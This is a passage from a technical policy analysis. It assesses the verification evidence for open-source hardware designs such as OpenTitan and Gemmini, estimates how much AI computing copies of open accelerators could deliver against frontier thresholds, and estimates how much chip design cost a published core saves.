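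The kind of bug is more informative than the number. Of the 42 new bugs Jia and colleagues reported, only six make a legal instruction give a wrong result or update. The rest involve illegal instructions, control registers, exceptions, memory protection and debugging. Many of these would hardly affect someone running their own AI programs on a stable copy of Linux. An assessor could also check whether repeated runs of the same tool find fewer new bugs over time, which would be better evidence of improvement than any single count.

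### OpenTitan's public record

OpenTitan has the most thorough public record of any design here. The first chip design for this root of trust, Earl Grey, is a small SoC in which the Ibex core runs the start-up software and directs specialised blocks:

- Read-only memory holds the first program, which checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it.
- One-time-programmable memory stores secrets and settings, and a key manager derives keys from the secrets.
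- Separate accelerators encrypt data, compute hashes and handle the very large numbers that digital signatures need.
- Another group of blocks turns electrical noise into random numbers.
- A life-cycle controller decides which debugging functions work as the chip moves from factory to customer.
- An alert handler collects signs of tampering and can shut parts of the chip down.

Bugs can arise in any of these blocks or in the connections between them, so good results for Ibex alone would not show that the whole design is correct. Under OpenTitan's rules, every block therefore gets separate grades for design and verification.

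| Stage | Design (D) | Verification (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The RTL does not work yet | Engineers are building the test bench |
| 1 | The block works but lacks some features | Engineers are still writing the planned tests |
| 2 | All features are in place | All planned tests exist; engineers are closing coverage gaps |
| 2S | All security countermeasures are in place | Tests cover the countermeasures |
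| 3 | Engineers have fixed all known bugs | Tests meet all coverage goals |

Maintainers propose each move between stages in the public repository, where others can challenge it. At the end, a technical committee reviews the specification, RTL, tests and coverage, and freezes that version. If a bug is found later, the block returns to development until it passes a new review. Adding a feature creates a new version, which starts again from the first stage.

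The table of blocks in OpenTitan's *Hardware* shows how often this happens. Version 2.1.0 of the block that contains Ibex is at D2S and V2S, while version 3.0.0 is at D1 and V0. Only six entries in the table, covering five blocks, have reached both D3 and V3. OpenTitan chips are nevertheless on sale, so a commercial product apparently does not need every block to reach the last stage.

Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports functional and code coverage above 90%, both for individual blocks and for Earl Grey as a whole, with more than 40,000 tests run every night. lowRISC's dashboard shows lower code coverage for the whole chip, at 85.4%, though functional coverage is 99.5%. It also shows 85.4% of 2,005 tests passing. In lowRISC's nightly run on 26 March 2026, three weeks after Google's announcement, only half of the V2S tests passed. The nightly runs probably use code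 that is still changing, so these failures don't show that the chips on sale are faulty.

Ibex's own results are better but still imperfect. On 27 June 2025 the core passed 1,511 of 1,530 tests, with 90.3% branch coverage, slightly below Chattar's standard. In one test, of how it leaves debugging mode, it passed three times out of five, and it did no better in lowRISC's run on 17 November. Few chip companies publish their failures like this, and publishing them makes the record more credible. Repeating the tests exactly would require a licence for the commercial Cadence simulator that lowRISC uses.

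OpenTitan took a long time to reach customers. Google and its partners launched the project publicly in 2019 and made an engineering sample before the production version. The project's release notes show that every block had reached at least D2 and V1 for production by April 2024. Nuvoton began fabrication in early 2025, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). In March 2026, Google announced that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale and that it expected to use OpenTitan in its data centres later that year. A second generation is under way, and the Caliptra project is reusing some of the blocks.

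The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC has also attacked OpenTitan's engineering and production chips, measuring them for leaked secrets and firing lasers at them to cause errors, according to its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*. The work led to several hardening measures for future chips, according to the institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. The institute worked with Google and lowRISC. Its description of the evaluation contains no measurements, so a reader can't tell how close the attacks came to succeeding.

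### How five other designs compare

Other open projects have less evidence, and it is of different kinds.

| Design | Public evidence from testing | Evidence from chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVA6 | Cascade, GoldenFuzz, and Jia and colleagues' check against the specification | Several research chips | Some reported bugs still lacked fixes in September 2026 |
| Rocket | Cascade, SimFuzz and ReFuzz | On sale in SiFive's version | SiFive's fixes and tests may not be in the free version |
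| BOOM | Cascade, SimFuzz and ReFuzz | A test chip of the second version | Recent tests cover later versions than the chip |
| NVDLA | An outside team ran three networks on an FPGA | Nvidia's Xavier products | The product may differ from the published files |
| Gemmini | Its developers ran Linux and five networks | Test chips | Each new setting produces a different design |

CVA6 has the best-documented faults of the five. De Vile, writing for RISC-V International, calls the OpenHW Group's family of cores "production-grade", but the 48 bugs that Jia and colleagues found in CVA6 are a reason to treat that label with caution. An analyst can at least look up those bugs and decide which matter. The evidence for Rocket is stronger on commercial use but weaker on the correctness of the exact files that anyone can download.

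The methods for checking processors don't transfer directly to NVDLA and Gemmini. Each accelerator has its own commands, so there is no shared specification like RISC-V's and no standard reference like Spike. Ordinary software can check the arithmetic by computing the same matrix product. Data movement is harder to check because the accelerator, the processor and the memory all have to act in the right order.

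Running a whole network is also a weak test, because an image classifier can still choose the right label when a small arithmetic bug makes some of its numbers slightly wrong. Comparing each layer's outputs with the expected values, number by number, is much stronger evidence than an accuracy score.

### A checklist for the assessor

For an unmodified design, these questions separate strong evidence from weak:

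- Which exact version and settings did the testers use, and are they the ones the builder would use?
- Do the tests check results, or only exercise the code?
- What lies in the parts that the tests did not cover?
- Who wrote the reference model? If the core's own developers did, both may have the same mistake.
- Has anyone outside the project tested the design, with which methods and for how long?
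- Which known bugs remain, and do they affect functions that the builder needs?
- Did any working chip come from the published files, or from a private version?
- Can an outsider rerun the tests, and with what tools?

Most builders will change something, and after each change some of the evidence that the design is correct no longer applies. Even a new combination of settings can expose a bug. In Jia and colleagues' study, 14 of the false reports described faults that exist in the code but appear only in combinations the developers don't support, so a builder who chose one of those combinations would have a real bug.

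| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | What is still useful |
|---|---|---|
| New generator settings, such as a larger cache or array | Coverage, proofs and chip results for the old settings | The test programs, once rerun |
| A new instruction | Comparison with standard Spike for any program that uses it | Tests of the existing instructions, once rerun |
| A new accelerator or other block | Whole-chip tests and security evaluations | Tests of the blocks that stay the same |
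| A different manufacturing process or layout | Measured speed and power, and resistance to laboratory attacks | RTL simulation and proofs |
| A different synthesis tool | Checks on the old synthesised circuit | RTL simulation and proofs |
| An update to a newer release | Sign-off and bug lists for the old release | The regression suite, once rerun |

The work needed to replace lost evidence depends on what the project published. A builder who modifies an OpenTitan block can start from the existing test plan and test bench, add tests for the change and run everything again. If the project published only the RTL, the builder must first write the tests, which requires people who understand the design almost as well as its designers do.

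## Estimating how much AI computing an open design could deliver

An open accelerator could pass every check on that list and still deliver far too little computing to matter for a rule about frontier AI. Gemmini, NVDLA and Coral NPU are blocks for devices such as cameras, robots and earphones. A builder who wants more computing can copy the block many times, since RTL costs nothing to duplicate. The three estimates below show where copying works and where it stops working. They all assume the builder can get chips manufactured as easily as any commercial designer, so they measure only what the published design contributes.

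The estimates in this section are in multiples of the Gemmini array that Genc and colleagues tested, which has 256 MAC units running at 1 GHz and a peak of 0.512 TOPS.

### Matching a data-centre chip

Nvidia lists 3,958 TOPS for the H100 on 8-bit integers. That figure relies on a shortcut that skips half the multiplications in networks with enough zeros among their weights. The ordinary, or dense, peak is half as high, at about 1,979 TOPS:

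1,979 ÷ 0.512 ≈ 3,900 arrays

This assumes that every array works in every cycle and that connecting them costs nothing.

Nvidia gives its current chip, Rubin, a dense peak of 17,500 trillion operations per second (TOPS) in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. About 34,200 arrays would match that. The count depends heavily on the number format. An Nvidia table reproduced by Wccftech lists Rubin at only 250 TOPS on 8-bit integers, which about 490 arrays would match. FP8 is the fairer basis because Rubin devotes far more hardware to it. To match Rubin in FP8, a builder would need floating-point arrays, which might not reach the same clock speed.

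Silicon area does not rule this out. With its memories and a Rocket core, one array occupies about 1.03 square millimetres in Intel's 22-nanometre process, so 3,900 arrays would need about 4,000 square millimetres. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) lists Nvidia's B200, the generation before Rubin, at 1,600 square millimetres. A newer process would shrink the arrays enough to close much of that gap. The harder problem is keeping thousands of arrays supplied with data.

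### The limit that memory sets

Memory, rather than arithmetic, limited the speed of the small Gemma model on Synaptics' board, because a language model rereads its weights for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes the same limit in data-centre chips.

This estimate assumes a model with 8 billion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, and a memory channel that delivers 25.6 gigabytes per second. That is half the bandwidth Ma and Patterson list for one module of DDR5, the ordinary memory in current servers.

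25.6 billion bytes per second ÷ 8 billion bytes per token = 3.2 tokens per second

Each token takes about 16 billion operations, so one array could produce 32 tokens per second if the weights arrived in time. The weights would arrive fast enough for only 3.2 tokens per second, so the array would sit idle 90% of the time and a second array would not increase the speed. At that rate, a reasoning model would need 26 minutes to write 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers.

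The estimate assumes one user, a model that uses all its weights for every token, and memory that always runs at full speed. It ignores the stored record of the conversation, which the hardware must also read for every token. According to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), that record can grow nearly as large as the model, which would roughly halve the speed.

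The table repeats the calculation for faster memory. The last column shows how many arrays one user's tokens could keep busy.

| Memory | Gigabytes per second | Most tokens per second, one user | Arrays kept busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel in the example | 25.6 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| One DDR5 module | 51 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| One stack of HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory | 1,638 | 205 | 6 |
| Nvidia H100 | 3,350 | 419 | 13 |
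| Nvidia Rubin | 19,200 | 2,400 | 75 |

Rubin can do as much arithmetic as 34,200 arrays, but even its memory could keep only 75 arrays' worth busy when serving one user. Data centres get around this by serving many users together, so that each weight they read contributes to many answers. On the 25.6-gigabyte-per-second channel, one array could serve ten users at 3.2 tokens per second each, and ten arrays could serve 100 users at the same speed. Extra arrays therefore raise total output without giving any user a faster answer. The gain from serving users together is also limited because each user has a separate conversation record.

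Extra arrays do speed up reading a prompt, because the model can process all the prompt's tokens at once. A 1,000-token prompt requires about 16 trillion operations. At peak speed, one array would finish them in 31 seconds and ten arrays in about three.

Copying the array can beat the limit only if the copies hold the whole model on-chip, so that its weights never have to be read from outside. Each Gemmini array has a 256-kilobyte scratchpad, so this would take about 30,500 arrays. At 22 nanometres, they would occupy more than 31,000 square millimetres of silicon, about 20 times as much as a B200. Ma and Patterson note that Cerebras and Groq built accelerators that used only on-chip memory, and that both later had to add external memory as models grew.

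### A training run of 10^25 operations

Suppose a builder wants to finish a run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in 90 days, and 40% of the arrays' capacity goes to useful work.

1. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so the machine must complete 1.29 × 10^18 useful operations per second.
2. At 40% utilisation, its peak must be 3.2 × 10^18 operations per second.
3. At 0.512 × 10^12 per array, that takes about 6.3 million arrays.

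The assumed 40% utilization is generous. Gemmini reached 36% of its peak throughput on ResNet-50 with a single array, and a large cluster loses more time waiting for data from other chips. At 10% utilization, the builder would need 25 million arrays. The count also assumes floating-point arrays, because 8-bit integers are too imprecise for ordinary training, and it assumes that these arrays run at the same clock speed.

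By the same arithmetic, about 1,600 H100s could do the run in FP8, or about 180 Rubins, fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. So the European threshold of 10^25 operations is now well below the frontier. Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt site list 40,000 Rubins with a combined peak of 7 × 10^20 operations per second in FP8. At 40% utilisation, that site would pass the threshold in about ten hours. Matching its peak would take 1.4 billion Gemmini arrays.

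### The largest open design proven in silicon

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna have already tried to build something much larger from open blocks. Their chip, Occamy, joins two chiplets, small dies that share one package. Scheffler, Benz and colleagues (2025) report in *Occamy* that the chip has 432 small RISC-V cores, each with its own short memory streams, and high-bandwidth memory beside each chiplet. A CVA6 core on each chiplet manages the rest. GlobalFoundries made the chiplets in a 12-nanometre process, and the RTL of the digital core is free to download.

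Occamy peaks at 6.144 trillion FP8 operations per second, according to *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026), which equals the peak of 12 Gemmini arrays. At that rate, matching an H100 would take about 320 Occamy modules, and the 10^25 run would take more than half a million. Scheffler and colleagues measured 4.1 trillion operations per second on real FP8 matrix multiplications.

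The same team has designed two successors. Ramora fits a third more computing into the same area, but only its computing section has a finished layout. Ogopogo is a concept for four larger chiplets at 7 nanometres. Scheffler and colleagues calculate that it would do 19% more computing per square millimetre than a B200, after adjusting for the manufacturing process, and conclude that the remaining gap is largely due to die size.

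That conclusion holds for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use, but not for AI. Ogopogo's estimated peak is 10.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Occamy does eight times as many operations in FP8 as in 64-bit, and if Ogopogo kept that ratio, it would reach about 82 trillion FP8 operations per second. An H100 is 24 times as fast in FP8, and a Rubin is more than 200 times as fast. Nvidia devotes much of its silicon to low-precision matrix units, which have no equivalent in Ogopogo's general-purpose cores.

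Open matrix units exist, and researchers have begun to combine them. *FlatAttention* (2026) models accelerators with up to 1,024 tiles, based on the open matrix engine RedMulE and the open on-chip network FlooNoC. The researchers checked their models of both blocks against the published RTL, but the complete accelerators exist only in simulation.

### What copying arrays does not supply

A useful machine also needs parts that move data, deliver power and run software. The table gives the most advanced open version of each.

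| Part | Open version | How mature |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip network | Yes, several | Laid out at 12 nm; at least one project is still maintained |
| Compiler | Yes, but each serves one design | Usable, often with hand-written code |
| Cluster software | Yes | Mature on GPUs; a new accelerator needs its own version of some parts |
| Interface to ordinary memory | In part | Taped out, with little maintenance or testing |
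| Interface to high-bandwidth memory | Occamy used a closed one | No open one in silicon |
| Chip-to-chip links | Yes, slow ones | Working in Occamy |
| Packaging | Research example only | Built once, with commercial partners |
| Power delivery | Mostly bought as parts | Standard engineering, redone for each board |

On-chip networks are the most developed part of open designs. Occamy connects its cores through crossbars, which give every sender a path to every receiver. A crossbar's area grows with the number of senders multiplied by the number of receivers, so doubling both quadruples it, and Occamy's crossbars already take up 31% of the computing area. FlooNoC instead gives each tile a small router that passes data to its neighbours, so its area grows only in proportion to the number of tiles. *A Lightweight High-Throughput Collective-Capable NoC for Large-Scale ML Accelerators* (2026)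 extends FlooNoC to add up results from many tiles as they travel through the network, a frequent step in AI work. ESP, Columbia University's open platform for building SoCs around such a network, had a new release in March (Seyoum, *Release 2026.1.0*, 2026).

High-bandwidth memory is the largest gap. Its interface has a digital controller and a PHY, the partly analogue circuit that drives the wires. Occamy's interface came from Rambus, a commercial supplier, and takes up a quarter of each chiplet. Scheffler and colleagues write that such circuits may be the biggest hurdle to more open designs, because they need specialist designers and depend closely on one manufacturing process. A builder with money can license the interface, but the machine would then no longer be built from public files alone. AnandTech reports that Rambus's customers receive the controller's source code and a finished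 layout of the PHY.

Open interfaces to slower memory are further along. In 2021 the chip company Wavious released one for LPDDR4x and LPDDR5, the memory used in phones, after taping it out in its own chiplet. AB Open notes that full verification requires proprietary Cadence software. A January 2024 snapshot in Ecosyste.ms' *Wavious DDR (WDDR) Physical interface (PHY) Hardware* shows that the hardware files were last updated in July 2021, four months after the repository opened. The open memory controller LiteDRAM also supports this kind of memory, but the tests AB Open describes were on an FPGA, which has ready-made circuits for the fastest signals.

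A university group has since made its own LPDDR4X interface at 12 nanometres, described in *A 4.266 Gbps/pin LPDDR4X PHY with an Integrated RISC-V Subsystem*. With the memory chip removed, Mestice, Feldmann and colleagues measured clean signals at half the standard's top speed. They reached full speed only in simulation. At the measured speed, 32 data lines would carry 8.5 gigabytes per second, enough for about one token per second from the 8-billion-parameter model. The group also writes that the research literature had no fully disclosed interface of this kind for an advanced process, so it either did not know of Wavious's files or did not count them.

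Links between packages matter most for training, because the chips must keep exchanging corrections to the weights. Occamy's link out of its package carries 1.33 gigabits per second, so sending 8 gigabytes, one byte for each weight of the example model, would take 48 seconds. An H100's links carry 900 gigabytes per second, half in each direction, and could send the same data in about 18 milliseconds. The link between Occamy's two chiplets is faster, at 64 gigabits per second, and Ramora's design raises that to about 1,040, but both links work only inside one package.

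Occamy shows that a university can package chiplets and high-bandwidth memory on a shared base, with GlobalFoundries, Rambus and Micron as partners, but the public RTL does not include that base. Power delivery is less of an obstacle. A 700-watt chip running at about one volt draws around 700 amperes, which requires careful board design, but the components are commercially available. Inefficiency makes the project more expensive but not impossible. At Occamy's measured FP8 efficiency, the 10^25 run would draw about 5 megawatts for 90 days, compared with a little over 1 megawatt for the H100s at their maximum rating.

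Open compilers exist for most of these designs, but they transfer poorly from one design to another. Occamy's team extended LLVM, a widely used open compiler, but programmers who want high speed still plan each data movement themselves. Tenstorrent, a company that sells AI accelerators, publishes its whole software stack. *A RISC-V Simulator for the Tenstorrent Tensix Architecture* (2026) describes an independent simulator of its chips, built from the company's documents and code. Tenstorrent's stack relies on the company's own instructions and memory layout, so it would not run on a grid of Gemmini arrays.

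Cluster software splits a model across many chips and recovers when one fails. PyTorch and similar open frameworks do this well on GPUs. For a new accelerator, somebody has to write the routines that exchange data between chips, and debug them on thousands of chips at once.

### Efficient models and large numbers of weak chips

These estimates assume a fixed model size and amount of training, but both can be reduced. Storing weights in four bits instead of eight doubles the speed from 3.2 to 6.4 tokens per second. Mixture-of-experts models speed up more because they use only some of their weights for each token. A model with 8 billion parameters that used 1 billion per token could reach about 25 tokens per second on the same memory channel, although it would still need memory for all 8 billion. If a better method reached the same ability with a tenth of the training, 630,000 arrays could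 replace 6.3 million.

The start-up Esperanto built a real design that used many modest chips with cheap memory. Its chip, the ET-SoC-1, has more than 1,000 RISC-V cores. *Esperanto Emerges From Stealth With 1,000-Core RISC-V AI Accelerator* (Ward-Foxton, 2021) reports about 800 TOPS from six chips on a card that draws less than 120 watts. Those are company figures, and the chips may not reach that speed at that power. If they do, each chip equals about 260 Gemmini arrays, and 15 chips match an H100's dense peak.

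The card's memory is more impressive than its arithmetic. eeNews Europe reports that it has up to 192 gigabytes of phone-type memory with a combined bandwidth of 822 gigabytes per second. In principle, that bandwidth is enough to generate about 100 tokens per second with the 8-billion-parameter model, or four or five with a 180-billion-parameter model. The real rate would be lower because the six chips would have to exchange many small messages for every token, and Ma and Patterson find that delays in such messages matter more than bandwidth. Despite the price surge of 2026, they also expect ordinary memory to keep getting cheaper relative to high-bandwidth memory in the long run, which would favour this approach.

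Esperanto closed in 2025, and the start-up Ainekko bought its designs and began to release them as open source. Peddie's *Ainekko acquires Esperanto IP* reports that the release leaves out blocks licensed from other companies, such as the PCIe controllers that connect a chip to its server. Anyone hoping to recreate the data-centre card would first have to restore these blocks. Ainekko has redirected the design from data centres to small devices. The OpenHW Foundation accepted the resulting platform as a project in 2026 and says that a 16-nanometre version is being taped out. Public development has been limited so far, with Eclipse Foundation's *CORE-ET Silicon Platform (ETSP)* counting 39 code changes by five people, all in May and June.

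The counterargument is therefore strong for running models but weaker for frontier training, because weak chips must exchange more data over slower links and the leading laboratories can use the same efficient methods on far larger machines.

### What open designs can do, by use

| Use | What it needs | What open designs supply |
|---|---|---|
| Device control | One small core | Everything important; products are on sale |
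| Small-model inference | One or a few arrays and ordinary memory | Most of the chip; the builder usually licenses the memory interface |
| Large-model inference | Tens to hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory, and several linked chips | The arithmetic and on-chip network; weak on memory and links |
| Frontier training | Thousands of the fastest chips, with floating-point units and very fast links | A small part of the machine |

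Small-model inference is already practical. At one byte per weight, Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma model could produce up to about 95 tokens per second on the 25.6-gigabyte-per-second channel, and computing them would take only a tenth of a single array's capacity.

Large-model inference is the hardest workload to estimate. A patient user or a batch job could accept a few tokens per second, and a builder could increase that rate by using many chips with ordinary memory. A service with many users who expect fast responses would need memory and links close to those of commercial accelerators. Here a published, proven memory interface would change the estimate far more than a larger compute array.

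To train frontier models, even a builder with a free and perfect array would still have to find or design nearly everything that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. A builder who could do that could probably design the array too.

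## Estimating how much expert work a published design saves

A published core is free to download, but it replaces only part of the work in a chip project. The saving depends on how much work each stage takes and how much of that work the core replaces.

### What a new chip costs

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) say in *Design Conductor* that a leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. They present this as common knowledge and cite no source. Their company, Verkor, is developing an AI system to reduce the cost.

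Many of the large figures for chip design costs come from one consultancy, International Business Strategies (IBS). Palma, Varadarajan and colleagues (2022) use its data in *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* to argue for more public funding of US chip design. They wrote the report for Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members would benefit from that funding. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* cautions that IBS gives the maximum cost of a design, and quotes lower IBS figures for the same processes. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports the highest IBS estimate, which is for a fairly large 2-nanometre chip.

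Independent estimates are much lower. The research firm SemiAnalysis says it has worked with several start-ups that made 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software and tape-out. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023), an academic proposal for a language-model accelerator at 7 nanometres, estimates one-time costs of $35 million, including masks, design tools, licensed blocks, packaging, server design and labour.

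For older processes, a teaching example in the University of Cambridge's *ASIC Costs* comes to about $8 million at 45 nanometres. In Semiconductor Engineering's *How Much Will That Chip Cost?*, a vice president of the design-tool company Synopsys gave a much higher figure in 2014 for a chip designed from scratch at 40 to 65 nanometres.

| Process | IBS estimates | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | $29 million | $40–50 million (Synopsys, 40–65 nm) |
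| 40–45 nm | $38 million | $8 million (Cambridge) |
| 28 nm | $40–51 million | – |
| 16 nm | $106 million | – |
| 7 nm | $217–298 million | $35 million (*Chiplet Cloud*); $50–75 million (SemiAnalysis) |
| 5 nm | $416–542 million | – |
| 2 nm | $725 million | – |

At 7 nanometres, the highest estimate is more than eight times the lowest. Part of the gap is probably because the estimates cover different kinds of chip, since a large SoC with many functions needs far more software than an accelerator that does one job. The lower figures are more useful for judging open designs, because a builder who starts from free RTL probably wants the cheapest chip that works.

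Older processes also have much cheaper masks, the stencils used to print a design onto silicon. In 2018 a full set cost about $1.5 million at 28 nanometres and less than $100,000 at 180 nanometres, according to Electronic Design's *The Economics of ASICs*. Several designs can share one set. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) paid about €15,000 for a slot on a shared 130-nanometre run.

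### How the work divides, and which parts a core replaces

Verification takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people who work on chips and FPGAs. The company's surveys from 2007 to 2012 found similar averages, from 49 to 56%. Siemens EDA also found that some projects spent more than 80% of their time on verification.

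Verification is a smaller share of total cost. In the IBS estimate for 2 nanometres, it accounts for $154 million, or 21%, while software accounts for $314 million, or 43%. Including software explains much of the difference, because without it verification is 37% of the IBS total, which is closer to the survey's figure. In the Cambridge example, hardware engineers account for only 15% of the cost, software engineers for 48% and masks for 36%.

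The table shows how an unmodified, well-tested core affects each stage.

| Stage | Effect of the published core |
|---|---|
| Specification | Shortens it: the builder still has to decide what the chip should do |
| RTL of the core | Removes it |
| Verification | Shortens it: the core has its own tests, but the whole chip needs new ones |
| Integration | Leaves it, and can add to it |
| Memory and input/output blocks | Leaves them |
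| Physical design | Leaves most of it |
| Packaging | Leaves it |
| First power-up | Leaves most of it |
| Software | Removes much of it for a RISC-V processor, and little for an accelerator |

Reuse can add integration work because somebody has to connect every reused block. Semico Research's *SoC Silicon and Software Design Cost Analysis* describes integration costs as rising with the number of blocks in a chip. A block may also need repairs first, as the published C910 did. However, reuse does reduce faults. An older industry survey reported by SemiWiki found that reused blocks contributed less to functional flaws than new design errors did.

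Open projects are starting to fill some of the other gaps on old processes. ECOS Team's *Open Source EDA + Open Source IP + Domestic Process* (2025) announces plans for an open interface to DDR3, an older kind of computer memory, on a 55-nanometre process. The team, based mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, expects the interface to bring open chips to about the level of a mainstream computer from 2005.

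### A formula for the saving

The total saving is a weighted sum:

share of work saved = sum over all stages of (stage's share of the work × fraction of that stage saved)

Suppose RTL takes 20% of the effort, verification 50% and everything else 30%. An unmodified core saves all of the RTL work and 60% of the verification. If the builder changes the core, much of the existing test evidence no longer applies, so the verification saving might fall to 20%.

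| Stage | Share of effort | Saved by an unmodified core | Saved by a modified core |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL | 20% | 100% of the stage = 20 points | 100% of the stage = 20 points |
| Verification | 50% | 60% of the stage = 30 points | 20% of the stage = 10 points |
| Everything else | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | **50%** | **30%** |

These inputs are illustrative, and the result for the modified core slightly overstates the saving because writing the changes is itself RTL work. If the core saved 90% of the RTL stage instead of all of it, the total would be 28%. The verification saving affects the total most. Changing it by ten percentage points changes the total by five, so an analyst should spend more time on a project's test records than on the size of its RTL.

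Counting software makes the saving smaller. With the IBS shares, and assuming that RTL is 10% of total cost, the unmodified core saves about 23% and the modified one about 14%. If existing RISC-V software halved a processor's software bill, the saving would grow by about 22 percentage points. But a builder who licensed a closed RISC-V core would get the same software, so most of that benefit comes from the open instruction set rather than the open design.

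The Cambridge example gives an even smaller result. Halving its hardware engineering bill of $1.25 million saves $625,000, or 8% of the total.

The formula also assumes the core makes up most of the chip. For a large AI accelerator, the published array might be only a small part of the RTL, and the builder would have to write and verify the rest.

Another limitation is that the formula counts hours of work regardless of who can do them. A team that saves half the hours still can't produce a chip if it has nobody who can do physical design. Palma and colleagues note that engineers who design one kind of chip often can't easily switch to another. Halving the work also doesn't halve the schedule, because the foundry takes just as long to make the chip.

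Design teams may also have to repeat the work. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on chip projects said their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most of the others went through several tape-outs. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline up to 2024 was especially steep among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own. A proven core removes one source of failure, but faults in power, clocking or the connections between blocks can still force another tape-out.

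### Chipyard and Berkeley's tape-out classes

Chipyard is the best test of how far reuse can go, because it supplies most of the digital parts of a small chip. Its library includes cores, caches, peripherals and a generator for on-chip networks. A companion program, Hammer, separates the design from the details of the manufacturing process, so a team can reuse much of its physical design setup when it changes foundry or tools. In 2025, Chipyard's interfaces to other chiplets and to the type of memory used in phones were still unfinished.

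*Taping Out Three Class Chips Per Semester in Intel 16 Technology* (Revina, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how students at Berkeley use it. In five weeks of laboratory exercises, they build a basic SoC with a Rocket core, a cache and peripherals. They then have about ten weeks to add their own blocks before tape-out. One such class taped out three chips in Intel's 16-nanometre process: COSMIC for audio, MELLIS for machine learning and SCµM-V24 for wireless sensors.

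The students needed little prior training in chip design. Undergraduates now make up 80 to 90% of the class, most study computer science, and only a third have taken a course in analogue circuits. In a second semester, students test the finished chips. The COSMIC chip ran a language model at an average of 23.8 tokens per second, though the model was presumably tiny, since an earlier class chip used one with 260,000 parameters.

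These students also had a lot of help. Intel donated fabrication and packaging and supplied the clock generator and the ring of input/output circuits. Apple paid for course staff and reviewed the designs. Students had taped out six class chips since 2021, so each new class could learn from earlier ones. COSMIC has 34 co-authors for a chip of four square millimetres, about 1/400 of the silicon in Nvidia's B200.

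*Speeding Towards Silicon* (2024), a student's account, describes the work that the framework still left to people. Four students designed an accelerator for convolutions in 15 weeks, relying on "tribal knowledge" because the tools kept changing and had little documentation. The accelerator was 150 times as fast as the processor alone in simulation, but 65 times as fast on the finished chip. The small team and short schedule suggest that a simple arithmetic array is not the scarce part of an AI chip.

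Berkeley's first class had more trouble after tape-out. About 20 students designed a radio chip called OsciBear in 2021 for TSMC's 28-nanometre process. According to UC Berkeley's *Bringup of OsciBear Chip*, a test of the chip's debug connector failed and the students could not work out why. The university did not offer an official class on first power-up until autumn 2022.

### Other student projects and small teams

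ETH Zurich rebuilt its chip design course in 2025 around Croc, a small open SoC that Zelioli, Sauter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Croc*. Hochschule München's *Design Your Chip 2026* (2026) describes a two-week course in Munich. Celerity was a more ambitious research chip with 511 RISC-V cores and a neural-network accelerator. Its builders were mostly junior graduate students at several US universities, according to UC San Diego's *Students Complete 'Arguably Most Complex Chip Ever Created in Academia'*.

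| Project | People and training | Time | Process | Outside help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley class | Mostly undergraduates; 34 people credited on one chip | 15 weeks | Intel, 16 nm | Donated fabrication; Apple reviews | Three chips taped out |
| Celerity | Junior graduate students and their professors | Nine months | 16 nm | US defence research funding | A complex working chip |
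| ETH Zurich, 2025 | 65 students, in teams of two | One semester | IHP, 130 nm | Complete starter chip; sponsored fabrication | 30 usable layouts from 33 projects; five fabricated |
| DTU, 2026 | 20 students with several courses in digital design | One semester | SkyWater, 130 nm | Staff had already made a test chip | One shared chip sent to the foundry |
| Munich, 2026 | 76 undergraduate and master's students | Two weeks, full time | An open process | Organised course | 14 layouts from 15 groups; five submitted |

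Scott Davidson, one of the Celerity students, said the RISC-V ecosystem was critical to making the nine-month schedule possible, though the team still faced "non-trivial challenges". Celerity is the strongest case for open cores because it was a large design on a process that was advanced for its time. But *The Celerity Open-Source 511-Core RISC-V Tiered Accelerator Fabric* also credits other shortcuts. The students repeated one small core hundreds of times and generated the neural-network accelerator from a higher-level program.

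*Croc* (2025), the earlier paper, reports that the smallest team, two bachelor's students, taped out Croc's first chip in November 2024. The chip runs at 82 MHz, which Zelioli and colleagues call comparable to commercial and research chips made in similar processes. The students used proven open blocks and open design tools at a university that has taught practical chip design for more than 35 years.

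Croc and the DTU course also show that open projects can save some physical design work on an old process. Croc's repository includes a working flow from RTL to layout, because the 130-nanometre rules are public. At 7 nanometres, a builder would have to set up that flow with commercial tools and the foundry's confidential rules.

Integration still took experience. DTU's six groups worked on separate parts of one chip, and somebody had to fix the interfaces between them, track the tests and freeze the design before the deadline. Pezzarossa and colleagues found it best to give this job to an experienced doctoral or postdoctoral researcher or a staff member. They also warn teams to plan the test board before tape-out. The pins of another chip they use for teaching run at too low a voltage for ordinary peripherals, so its board needs extra circuits.

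China's One Student One Chip programme is a useful comparison because its students design a RISC-V processor from scratch, as 解 explains in *One Student One Chip*. Those who progress far enough get a free tape-out. In the first session, in 2019, five undergraduates took four months with help from a teaching team, according to RISC-V International's *BOSC*.
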